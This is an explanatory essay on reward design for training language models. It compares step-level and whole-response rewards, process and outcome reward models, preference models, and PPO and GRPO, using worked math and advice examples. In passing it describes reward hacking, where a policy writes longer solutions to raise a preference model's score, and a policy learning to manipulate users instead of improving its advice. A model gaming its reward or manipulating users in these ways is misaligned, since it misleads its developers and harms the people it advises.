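# Step-level and whole-response reward signals for tasks without checkable answers

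## What is judged, and who or what can judge it

A large language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring method gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reward can cover the whole response or each step separately. The choice matters because training strengthens whatever earns the reward, which may differ from what the developers wanted.

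Rewards are easy to compute in mathematics and programming, because a program can compare an answer with a known one or run code against tests. Much everyday use of language models, including writing, can't be checked this way. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, cite OpenAI figures that put writing at roughly a quarter of all usage and about 40% of work-related messages.

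### What a reward does in training

Researchers call the model in training the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the next action given the situation so far. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus everything already written, and the action is the next piece of text. A round of training runs roughly as follows. The policy writes an attempt at a task, often several attempts at the same one. A program, or a model that imitates people's verdicts, scores them. The training algorithm then changes the policy's internal weights slightly, so that the choices in high-scoring attempts become more probable and the choices in low-scoring attempts less so. The cycle repeats over many tasks. (The same scores are useful without any training: in best-of-N, a developer samples N attempts and keeps the one with the highest score.)

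Take a small problem. A baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls, sells 50, bakes 8 more, and packs what she has into bags of 2. How many bags does she fill? The policy writes:

1. 6 × 12 = 72 rolls.
2. 72 − 50 = 22 rolls left.
3. 22 + 8 = 32 rolls after the second batch.
4. 32 ÷ 2 = 16 bags.

The right answer is 15. A program that checks only the last number finds 16 and gives the attempt a zero. That zero applies to all four lines, although lines one and two are correct and so is the division in line four. Credit assignment means working out which parts of an attempt caused its success or failure. With only a single score at the end, the training algorithm has to infer which part was at fault from many attempts that differ in different places.

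Feedback of this sort, one verdict on the final result or on the whole attempt, is outcome supervision. Process supervision is feedback on the individual steps. The formal difference is small. Suppose an attempt has $K$ steps and step $k$ earns $r_k$. Training aims at a high expected total

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_K ,$$

and, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, set out in their survey, an outcome reward is the case in which every term except the last is zero. The baker attempt earns 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 from the answer check. A step judge might give it 1 + 1 + 0 + 0, which at least points at line three. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the trade-off in these terms: outcome rewards are cheap where a checker exists but sparse, while process rewards are denser, harder to collect, and easier to exploit if their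 designer has specified them badly.

The meaning of "step" depends on the task. In a mathematical solution, it is usually a line of reasoning. In an essay it may be a sentence or a longer segment, in a conversation it may be one turn, and in the work of an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a search engine) it may be a tool call. Pan and colleagues note that many systems simply split the text at markers such as "Step 1", and that the ambiguity about what counts as a reasoning step is itself a design problem.

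### Scope and backing

How much of the work a judge looks at is independent of whether its verdict rests on a reliable check or on judgement. People often confuse the two, mostly because the best-known examples vary both at once: a program checks the final answer of a sum, while a person reads through the working. A verifiable task is one whose result a program can reliably check against a known answer or test. A non-verifiable objective, such as helpfulness or good prose, has no such check, so quality is a matter of judgement.

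The reward used to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, is the standard example of a program judging whole responses. According to the survey by Pan and colleagues, it had one component for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Programs can also judge steps. The same survey describes THOR, a method for mathematical reasoning with code, which rewards both the correct final answer and each step whose code executes successfully. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) lists checks on intermediate arithmetic among the rewards that a program can compute, and such a check would catch the error in line three of the baker solution.

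Step judgements often rest on opinion, even in mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used human annotators to label the lines of school-level solutions because they had no reliable way to get the labels from a program. In one of their examples, a man changes his face mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day, and the problem asks how many masks he uses in two days. The model computes 3 × 2 = 6, writes that "there are 2 days in a day", then computes 6 × 2 = 12. An arithmetic checker would pass this solution because both multiplications and the final answer are right, even though the sentence between them is nonsense. Uesato and colleagues measure this problem with the trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose written reasoning contains at least one wrong step.

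| | A program's check backs the verdict | The opinion of a person or model backs the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Each step** | Running the code in each step of a mathematical solution and rewarding the steps that execute | An annotator marking the first wrong line of a worked solution |
| **The whole attempt** | Matching the final answer against a known answer | A preference model scoring a finished story or a piece of advice |

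Developers often train a separate model to do the scoring. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, and an outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a whole attempt reaches a correct result. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that PRMs are learned models rather than ground-truth verifiers, so they can carry biases and a policy can exploit them. An ORM is also a learned model, but its training labels come from checked answers. It is therefore useful to trace a score back to the labels behind it, even when a program assigns the score. Zhang and colleagues turned about 20,000 preference records into multiple-choice questions in which the policy picks the better of two responses, and they used a program to mark its choices. The marking is exact, but the answer key only records which response a person or model preferred.

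### Where preference models belong

A preference model learns from comparisons in which a judge, either a person or another language model, sees two complete responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The preference model learns to score each response so that the gap between two scores predicts the judge's pick, normally using the Bradley-Terry formula.

A preference model scores finished responses, as outcome supervision does, but without a verified outcome. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a preference model's output as a learned preference or utility signal, in which only the differences between scores are meaningful and a single score is not a probability of being correct. Terminology can hide the lack of a verified outcome. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classes any whole-response scorer as an outcome reward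 model, whether the score stands for a correct answer or for human preference. The RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, separates the Bradley-Terry model from outcome and process reward models. This is safer because "outcome reward" could otherwise refer to either a matched answer or a reader's preference.

According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), preference models struggle to learn correctness in mathematics and rely instead on proxies such as how detailed a solution is. A policy trained with such a model can then get a higher reward by writing longer solutions that reach the same wrong answer. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its measured reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure.

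Rubrics and generative judges make the reasons for a verdict easier to inspect, though the verdict is still an opinion. A rubric lists weighted criteria for a judge to score against. A generative judge is a language model that writes out an assessment before giving its score or verdict. Both can be used on individual steps or whole responses.

### When only the final answer has a key

In some tasks, the final answer can be checked but the steps leading to it cannot. A search agent, for example, answers a factual question by writing queries and reading the results until it is ready to answer. In *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) give such an agent a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The "non-verifiable" in their title refers to the steps. There is no reference for what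 each query should be, and a query's results are an unreliable measure of its quality, because a sensible query may return nothing useful and a clumsy one may find the right page by luck.

Xu and colleagues therefore trained a generative judge to score each search step against general principles such as relevance and consistency. They also assembled about 2,000 examples of steps labelled right or wrong. Their judge agreed with the labels 61.3% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the same underlying model without this training. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the steps appear hard to judge even when a task's final answer can be checked.

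Some of the steps toward an answer may still be checkable. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) scores the intermediate products of an agent's work by whether they meet the task's explicit conditions and are supported by the recorded evidence. If the agent reports a figure from a web page, one can check whether the page contains it, but that doesn't establish whether opening the page was a good idea.

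### Finding the first wrong step

Uesato and colleagues told their annotators that a step contains a major mistake if the information in it is incorrect, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing that step. The annotator marks the first such step. Every step before it counts as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. This works well for the baker example. Line three is the first wrong step, because twenty-two plus eight is thirty. Line four divides correctly but carries over the error, so its label could be disputed, but the convention counts it as incorrect.

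Now suppose someone writes that after six years in a job they feel stuck, that their manager has twice passed them over for promotion, and that a friend's new company has offered them more interesting work for less money. Should they leave? The policy replies, again in four lines:

1. It sounds as though your employer has stopped valuing you.
2. Before deciding, work out how many months your savings would cover.
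3. If they would cover six months, take the offer.
4. Tell your manager in person, and keep it friendly.

Readers can disagree about which line of a reply is a mistake. One might object to line one because it takes one side's account of a quarrel at face value. Another might see line one as ordinary kindness but object to line three, which was written without any information about rent or children. A third might like line three best because it answers the person's question, and some would mark no mistakes.

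The annotators' definition is of little help here. Its first half covers incorrect information, so it would apply to a checkable error such as a misstated legal notice period, which even this reply could contain. But most of the lines don't state information of that kind. The second half depends on whether the correct solution is still within reach, and here there is no correct solution. The readers might disagree less with more time and better instructions, but they would be deciding what good advice is, which goes well beyond spotting an error.

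Judging the whole reply is still difficult. The RLHF Book's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists several problems with comparison data: preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, can be circular, and reduce several qualities to one number. A reader who values candour and a reader who values warmth will rank two replies differently. The true outcome, whether the person is better off two years later, comes far too late to train on and depends heavily on luck. Still, nearly anyone can say which of two replies they would rather have received, while far fewer could say where the worse one first went wrong.

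### Two rules that disagree

That contrast leads to a common rule, which is to reward individual steps in tasks that have clear ones, usually mathematics, and to use a preference model for helpfulness, engagement and other qualities. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the main reason for this rule in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, where they say that step-level supervision is costly and hard to define when intermediate correctness is ambiguous. Comparing responses is easier for the judge, but a bare preference records only which response won, not why. The same passage also cites Uesato and colleagues for the claim that step supervision substantially outperforms outcome supervision, but they found similar rates of wrong final answers with both methods and an advantage for step supervision mainly in the reasoning.

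Uesato and colleagues themselves drew a nearly opposite rule, that outcome feedback tends to suit cases with "a reliable and complete evaluation metric" and process feedback suits the others. A metric is reliable if it gives the right verdict and complete if it covers everything one cares about. Completeness is the harder requirement to meet. A low rate of wrong answers is close to all that matters when a user can quickly validate an answer, but the face-mask solution is not good enough for a pupil who will learn from it, even though its answer of 12 is correct. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where a verifier that scores only the last action can reward a policy for a right decision reached by a procedure that would not stay reliable if the case changed.

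Under this complete-metric rule, reported satisfaction with the job reply is a poor target to optimise, partly because a policy might learn to manipulate the user instead of improving the advice. Uesato and colleagues gave that concern as a motivation but had not yet tested it empirically. Their experiments covered one set of school mathematics problems, and they expected process and outcome feedback to differ more on other tasks. They also conceded that process feedback requires more human understanding of the task, and the clear-steps rule concerns this same requirement.

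Pan and colleagues go further and call process granularity "structurally necessary" in non-verifiable reasoning because outcome signals there are absent or unreliable. They don't test this claim, and their table of recommendations is milder, listing either a generative PRM or a language model judge for open-ended output. The language model judge may well read the response as a whole. Their inference also has a gap, because a missing check on the result is a reason to look for another signal but doesn't make the steps easier to judge. If readers can't agree whether the job reply is good, they may not agree about its third line either.

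The two rules give different recommendations for both examples. For the baker, the clear-steps rule calls for scoring each line, while the complete-metric rule requires checking only the number of bags unless somebody needs the working. For the job reply, the clear-steps rule calls for a preference model, while the complete-metric rule calls for judging the steps. Choosing between the rules requires evidence on whether judges who cannot verify a result can still tell a good step from a bad one, and whether a policy trained on their step verdicts turns out better than one trained on a verdict about the whole response.

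## How each reward signal is built and used in training

Developers usually build outcome reward models, process reward models and preference models the same way. They take a pretrained language model, change it to read a problem and a response and output a score instead of text, and train it on labelled examples. The three types differ in their labels and in their loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

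### One label per attempt

To train an outcome reward model for mathematics, a developer samples many solutions to each problem, and a program gives a solution the label $y = 1$ if its final answer matches the known one and $y = 0$ if not. The model reads the solution and outputs $p$, its estimate of the probability that the solution is correct. The usual loss is the cross-entropy,

$$L_{\text{ORM}} = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big],$$

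with natural logarithms. Only one of the two terms counts for any given attempt. The baker solution, which ends at 16 bags instead of 15, has $y = 0$. A model that gives it a 0.7 chance of being correct incurs a loss of −log 0.3, or 1.20, and a model that gives it 0.2 incurs 0.22.

The RLHF Book describes the standard outcome reward model (ORM) as making a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word), with every token in a solution given the same label. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their ORM this way in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using a set of hard mathematics problems called MATH, and took the prediction at the last token as the solution's score. Because the baker solution ends in a wrong answer, the model is trained toward 0 on all of its lines, including "6 × 12 = 72". Other attempts that contain the same line and end correctly train the model toward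 1 on it.

### One label per step

A process reward model gets a label $y_k$ for each step $k$, here a line of working, and outputs a probability $p_k$ at the end of each line. The loss adds up the same cross-entropy over the lines:

$$L_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big[\,y_k \log p_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k)\,\big],$$

where $m$ is the first wrong step, or the last step if none is wrong. Suppose the model scores the baker's four lines 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9. The first two lines are correct and the third is wrong, so the loss is −log 0.95 − log 0.9 − log 0.6, about 0.67. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, divide the sum by the number of labelled steps, which stops long solutions from weighing more than short ones.

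*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) expresses the same objective as locating the first error, which is what a PRM learns to do when it is trained on labels up to that error. With the scores above, the probability that the first error falls on line three is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.51, and its negative logarithm is again 0.67.

Line four does not enter the loss, and researchers justify this in different ways. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* says that "correct" becomes ambiguous after an error. Lee and colleagues describe a common assumption that everything after the error is also wrong. Lightman and colleagues stop at the first mistake to keep the amount of labelling work similar for step-level and whole-response supervision, because without an answer key, deciding that a solution is wrong already requires finding its first mistake.

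The convention suits a chain of deductions. It works less well when a model corrects its own mistake, which Lee and colleagues report as a weakness of step scoring on long solutions. It hardly fits the reply about leaving a job, where a poor first line does not make the second line poor. A step judge for advice would therefore have to score each line independently of the lines before it.

### One comparison per pair

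A preference model scores two responses, A and B, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into a probability that the judge prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose two replies to the job question score 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts a 0.69 chance of the first reply being preferred. If the judge chose the first reply, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap a little. If the judge chose the second, the loss is 1.17 and training narrows the gap. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same losses, since the formula uses only the difference.

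The formula comes from ranking players who meet many times. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out that a response in a preference dataset is typically compared with only one other response, once, whereas 130 models on a public chatbot leaderboard averaged more than 26,000 matches each. The reward model therefore has to infer a response's score from features it shares with other responses. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can recover differences in reward this way, given enough data and a smooth enough true reward. They also argue that a developer doesn't need accurate probabilities, because picking the best of several responses only requires ranking them correctly.

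A choice between two responses doesn't record how strong the preference was. According to the RLHF Book, Meta addressed this in Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the score gap in the loss, so that a clear preference requires a larger gap than a narrow one. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. The book also explains that a model trained only on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution is still a Bradley-Terry model, not an ORM, because it learns to rank the two solutions rather than estimate the chance that either is correct.

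### Two quantities called a step reward

A step reward may measure whether the work so far is correct, or how likely the attempt is to succeed from that point. Uesato and colleagues trained a model for each, and both models produced a prediction after every line. The process reward model (PRM) was trained on labels recording whether the steps so far were correct, and the outcome reward model (ORM) on labels recording whether the attempt reached the right answer.

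Whether a step is correct doesn't always match the chance of reaching the right answer from it. Line three of the baker solution is wrong, but a capable model that continues from it might write "wait, 22 + 8 is 30" and still arrive at 15 bags, so the chance of success could stay fairly high. A line can also be correct without helping to solve the problem. Lightman and colleagues saw this early in their data collection, when labellers extended solutions one approved step at a time and many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that barely moved toward an answer. Their detailed labelling instructions combine correctness and progress, counting a step as positive if it is correct and makes progress, and as neutral if it is correct but does not.

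Some methods reward the change in prospects. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, define the reward of step $k$ as

$$r_k = Q_k - Q_{k-1},$$

where $Q_k$ is the expected final reward once step $k$ is on the page. If the chance of reaching 15 bags is 0.8 after line two and 0.3 after line three, line three earns −0.5. For the job reply, "correct so far" has little meaning, while "how well is this reply likely to turn out" does have one, provided something can grade the finished replies.

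### Where step labels come from

The most direct way to get step labels is to have people write them. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They accepted only labellers who agreed with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of trial questions. The labellers saw each problem's correct final answer, but not a worked solution. For most of the project, they were given solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. The project therefore used an answer key both to help the labellers and to select the solutions they saw, and neither would be possible when labelling advice or prose.

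Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with repeated attempts. Their procedure for labelling step $k$ runs as follows.

1. Cut the solution off after step $k$.
2. Have a language model, the completer, finish it $N$ times.
3. Compare each of the $N$ final answers with the known answer.
4. Set the label to 1 if any of them is right (the hard estimate), or to the fraction that are right (the soft estimate).

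If seven of eight continuations from line two of the baker solution reach 15 bags, the soft estimate is 0.875 and the hard estimate is 1. If only one of eight from line three corrects the slip and reaches 15, the soft estimate falls to 0.125, but the hard estimate is still 1, so the wrong line is labeled correct. More continuations make such a correction more likely, and Wang and colleagues saw the accuracy of their hard labels decline beyond four continuations for this reason. They still used hard labels with eight continuations, because hard labels fitted standard training software and choosing them over soft labels made no substantial difference to the finished PRM.

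These labels measure the chance of success, which depends on the completer as much as on the step. A weak completer may fail even after a sound step, while a strong one may recover from a bad step. Yuan and colleagues therefore argue that soft estimates tend to be too low on difficult problems and hard estimates too high. Labeling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step also takes 80 further attempts, and in their measurements this approach used about 39 times as much computation as training an ORM.

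The remaining source of step labels is a model that judges each step. Lee and colleagues used solutions in 14 subjects with steps labeled by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label training data for smaller ones, counting a step as wrong if the large model gave the negative label a probability above 20%. A judging model needs no answer key and can label steps in advice as readily as steps in algebra, but a PRM trained on its labels also learns its mistakes.

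### Continuations without an answer key

Continuation labels save human effort because comparing each continuation with a known answer replaces human grading. If a developer has a model finish the job reply eight times from line two, there is no answer to compare the eight replies with, so neither estimate can be computed. For tasks without checkable answers, step labels therefore have to come from people or judging models.

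One way to bring it back would be to grade the continuations with a preference model. Line $k$ would then earn $\bar r_k - \bar r_{k-1}$, where $\bar r_k$ is the average score of the replies completed from line $k$. If completed replies average 0.9 from line two and 0.5 from line three, then line three ("take the offer") earns −0.4. Taking differences also removes the arbitrary constant in preference scores. Only the soft estimate carries over, because nobody has defined what score counts as a success.

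The construction is coherent, but it measures only how much a line changes the preference model's expected score. If that model gives long replies higher scores, lines that tend to lead to long replies will earn reward. The continuations help with credit assignment by showing where in a reply the expected score rose or fell, but they add no information about the quality of the advice beyond what the preference model already captures.

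### Turning step scores into one score

Best-of-N needs a single score for each candidate, so a PRM's step scores must be combined, usually by taking their minimum, product or mean. The table applies each rule to the baker solution, whose steps score 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, and to the same solution with four trivial lines added, each scoring 0.95.

| Rule | Four lines | With four trivial lines added | What raises the score |
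|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.40 | Repairing the weakest line |
| Product | 0.31 | 0.25 | Firmer lines, and fewer of them |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.87 | Firmer lines, including filler |

Taking the minimum of the line scores rates a solution by its worst line. The product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, if each score is the probability that a line is correct given that the earlier ones are. It also tends to be lower for longer solutions, since twenty lines at 0.95 multiply out to only 0.36. With the mean, good lines can make up for a fatal one, which is odd in a proof but could be reasonable for a reply whose parts stand more or less alone.

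The choice of how to combine step scores has mattered little for picking among finished solutions. When Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive, they got 78.2% of test problems right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When they counted neutral steps as negative, the product got 77.4% and the minimum 77.8%. Lee and colleagues also tried the mean and the last step's score, and found marginal differences, with the minimum slightly ahead. I would not assume the same holds in training, where a policy can change how many lines it writes.

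Adding 1 to every Bradley-Terry score doesn't change how any two whole responses compare. But if a developer scores each line separately and sums the scores, the same shift adds ten points to a ten-line reply and only four to a four-line reply, which can change which reply scores higher.

### Where the reward enters training

Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy. Their results therefore show how well a PRM selects solutions, but not what a policy would learn from being trained with one.

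Uesato and colleagues trained policies by expert iteration, in which the policy writes many candidates and then learns to imitate the one with the highest reward. With their ORM, they sampled 96 full solutions and kept the one that scored highest. With their PRM, they sampled 96 candidates for the next line, kept the highest-scoring one, and repeated this until the policy reached an answer or had written 15 lines. They didn't need to combine the step scores into one, because they selected each line separately.

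Most current methods instead adjust the policy's probabilities directly. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey, give the basic update as

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat A \; \nabla \log \pi(a)\big],$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the policy gives to what it wrote and $\hat A$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better that turned out than a baseline. Writing with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and writing with a negative one less so. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets its baseline from a second network, the value function, which predicts the reward still to come from each point in the text. PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy.

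With an outcome reward, PPO receives one score at the end, and only the value function's predictions can give different lines different credit. Wang and colleagues instead gave PPO a PRM score at the end of every line. A line's credit also includes later rewards, since the line may have made them possible. If the baker's lines earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, and later rewards count in full, the totals from each line onward are 2, 1, 0 and 0. PPO then subtracts the value function's predictions from these totals.

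What the step rewards measure now makes a difference to length. A policy that earns 1 for every correct line can earn more by splitting its work into more lines. Rewarding changes in the chance of success avoids this, because the terms cancel in the sum:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (Q_k - Q_{k-1}) = Q_K - Q_0 .$$

With accurate estimates, the total depends only on where the attempt started and how it ended, and filler earns nothing.

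### Comparing attempts at the same prompt

The value function in PPO is often about as large as the policy itself, which makes it expensive to train and store. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without it. As Yang and colleagues describe the method, the policy writes a group of $G$ attempts at one prompt, each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

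Every token of the attempt then gets this same advantage. A penalty also limits how far the policy drifts from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself.

Suppose the policy attempts the baker problem four times and only one attempt reaches 15. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. In the attempt that ends at 16 bags, the first two lines are correct but get the same −0.58 as the faulty third line. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM broadly, as anything that divides an attempt into steps and rewards each one, so an outcome reward counts as a trivial PRM with one step.

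This is less of a problem when the attempts overlap. If all four begin with the same two lines and have the same length, those lines receive 1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which cancels out, so the update comes from the parts where the attempts differ. But four replies to the job question may share no sentence at all. And when every attempt in a group earns the same reward, none is above the mean and the group provides no training signal.

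GRPO works with preference scores as well as with checked answers, because subtracting the group's mean removes the arbitrary constant in preference scores. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify tiny differences. If four replies score 1.21, 1.20, 1.20 and 1.19, the top one gets an advantage of +1.41 and the bottom one −1.41, so a tiny difference in score produces a full-sized update. Best-of-N only needs the reward model to put replies in the right order, but GRPO also uses the gaps between their scores.

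### Step rewards from whole-response labels

It is possible to get step scores without any step labels. Yuan and colleagues train an ordinary outcome model but define its score in a particular way, as a comparison between two language models:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} .$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, $\pi_\theta$ starts as a copy of it and changes in training, and $\beta$ sets the scale of the reward. A response scores highly if the trained model assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does. The labels still apply to whole responses, and the loss can be the cross-entropy or the Bradley-Terry loss. Using the Bradley-Terry loss here gives direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers more often use to train the policy itself.

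A language model's probability for a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum and the score can be split into one part per step. The four lines of the baker solution might contribute +0.2, +0.1, −0.5 and −0.05, for a total of −0.25. Training acted directly only on the total, pushing it down because the answer was wrong. The split among the lines comes from patterns across many attempts.

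Yuan and colleagues show what the running total means. After step $k$ it equals

$$q_k = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\big],$$

where the expectation runs over ways in which the reference model might finish the response. The derivation is short. By definition $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Averaging over the reference model's endings cancels its probabilities for those endings, the trained model's probabilities for them sum to one, and the ratio for the part already written remains. This average always lies between the mean final score and the highest one, approaching the mean when $\beta$ is large and the maximum when it is small. The implicit reward therefore belongs with the soft and hard continuation estimates and measures prospects rather than correctness. It avoids having to generate any continuations.

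The identity holds for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that the step scores agree with the model's own scores for finished responses, but not that those scores are any good. To test the scores, Yuan and colleagues used 33,000 mathematics prompts with eight solutions each, then picked among solutions written by three different models. Average accuracy was 50.4% with the DPO version, 48.4% with the cross-entropy version and 47.8% with their own reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd*. They report that all their variants beat the baselines, but in their own table one of the four, trained with an objective called KTO, reached only 45.7%. Further training on *Math-Shepherd* step labels brought no gain, which they caution may reflect noise in those labels. The DPO version also became much worse at solving problems itself, falling from 45.2% to 25.8%.

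Other methods also reduce the need for step-level annotation. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists FreePRM, which derives provisional step labels from whether the final answer was correct, and SP-PRM, which transfers what an outcome reward model has learned to step scoring.

The DPO loss needs only preferences, so the implicit method would also score each line of the job reply without anyone having to judge individual lines. Those scores would divide the preference for the whole reply among its lines, with the same limits as scores from continuations that a preference model grades. Yuan and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics, where adding general-purpose preference data to the training set slightly lowered accuracy.

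## What theory says about when step labels are needed

When each attempt gets only one score, it takes many attempts to learn which steps helped or hurt. Step labels are useful but not essential if the number of attempts needed grows slowly with task length, but if it grows exponentially, long tasks are impractical without them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove slow growth under one set of assumptions, and Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves exponential growth under another.

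### Recovering step rewards from totals

Given enough shop receipts that list the items bought but show only the total, one can work out the price of each item. Jia and colleagues similarly infer the rewards of individual steps from recorded attempts, each with $H$ steps and a known total reward $R$. They assume that taking action $a$ in situation $s$ has a true reward $r^*(s,a)$, and that $R$ is the sum of these rewards over the attempt.

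1. Split the recorded attempts into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sums come closest to the recorded totals, by minimizing $\sum \big(\sum_{h} r(s_h,a_h) - R\big)^2$ over a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate functions.
3. Use $\hat r$ to give a reward to every step in the second half.
4. Pass the second half to any training algorithm that expects step rewards.

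Their Theorem 1 limits how far the fitted rewards can mislead. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward the policy would receive, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the average total the fitted rewards predict for it. The policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ generated the $n$ recorded attempts, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. The size of the candidate set and the allowed failure probability $\delta$ matter little because they enter through a logarithm. $C$ measures how well the recorded attempts cover what the new policy does.

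Halving the error bound takes four times as many attempts. Keeping it the same on a task with twice as many steps takes eight times as many, provided $C$ doesn't change. This is what Jia and colleagues mean when they say that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon". Those factors can still be large. They also adapted ARMOR, an existing algorithm that uses step rewards, to work from total rewards. Unless the total reward stays between 0 and 1 however long the task is, their guarantee requires $H^3$ times as many attempts as the original algorithm's, or 1,000 times as many for ten steps. This compares two upper bounds, so the real gap may be smaller, and they leave that question open.

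The theorem guarantees accurate totals, but not accurate step scores. Suppose every attempt starts with one kind of line and ends with another. A fitted function could overrate every opening line by 0.5 and underrate every closing line by 0.5, and the errors would cancel, leaving the totals exactly right. A policy trained on those totals would do no worse, but the step scores would mislead a student trying to find out which line was wrong.

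The total reward also has to reflect whatever the developer cares about. An answer check scores only the final answer, so a policy can't learn from it to avoid the nonsensical sentence in the face-mask solution, no matter how much data there is.

### What good coverage means

The quantity $C$ is the state-action concentrability. For each situation and action, we divide the probability that the new policy reaches that situation and takes that action by the same probability for the policy that generated the data. $C$ is the largest of these ratios. If the new policy reaches a situation and takes a particular action there in 60% of its attempts, and the data-generating policy did so in 3%, $C$ is at least 20.

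An older and much stricter measure compares whole attempts instead. Take a task with 20 steps and two options at each, where the situation at each step does not depend on earlier choices. The recorded policy chose at random, and the new policy always takes the first option. The new policy makes each of its moves twice as often as the recorded one did, so $C$ is 2. But the sequence it always follows had a probability of one in $2^{20}$ in the data, so the ratio for whole attempts is about a million. Jia and colleagues show that $C$ is enough even when the data contain only totals.

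The proof depends on different attempts passing through the same situation. Errors in the fitted step rewards could cancel within each recorded attempt but not when a new policy combines the steps differently. However, if many attempts reach one situation through different histories and continue from it in different ways, the total error before that point must be nearly the same in all of them. Otherwise, the fitted rewards would not add up to some of the recorded totals. A new policy can therefore safely combine steps from different attempts if it stays among well-visited situations.

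A language model's situation is everything written so far, so two attempts that differ in one early word never reach the same situation afterwards. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of direct preference optimisation (DPO), where they note that state-action concentrability essentially reduces to the ratio for whole attempts when each token is an action. In the 20-step example, $C$ would go from 2 back to a million. The theorem helps most where different histories lead to the same situation, as when a robot reaches the same position by two routes.

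It also assumes a fixed set of attempts, while PPO and GRPO collect new ones as the policy changes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm for learning from totals in that setting, but also describes a problem that existing methods solve efficiently with step rewards and no method can solve efficiently from totals alone.

### From totals to comparisons

Jia and colleagues extend the result to step rewards fitted to Bradley-Terry preferences between whole attempts. The new bound depends on coverage and length in the same way, but is multiplied by $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the range of possible total rewards. This factor is about 7 when $V$ is 1 and about 110,000 when $V$ is 5.

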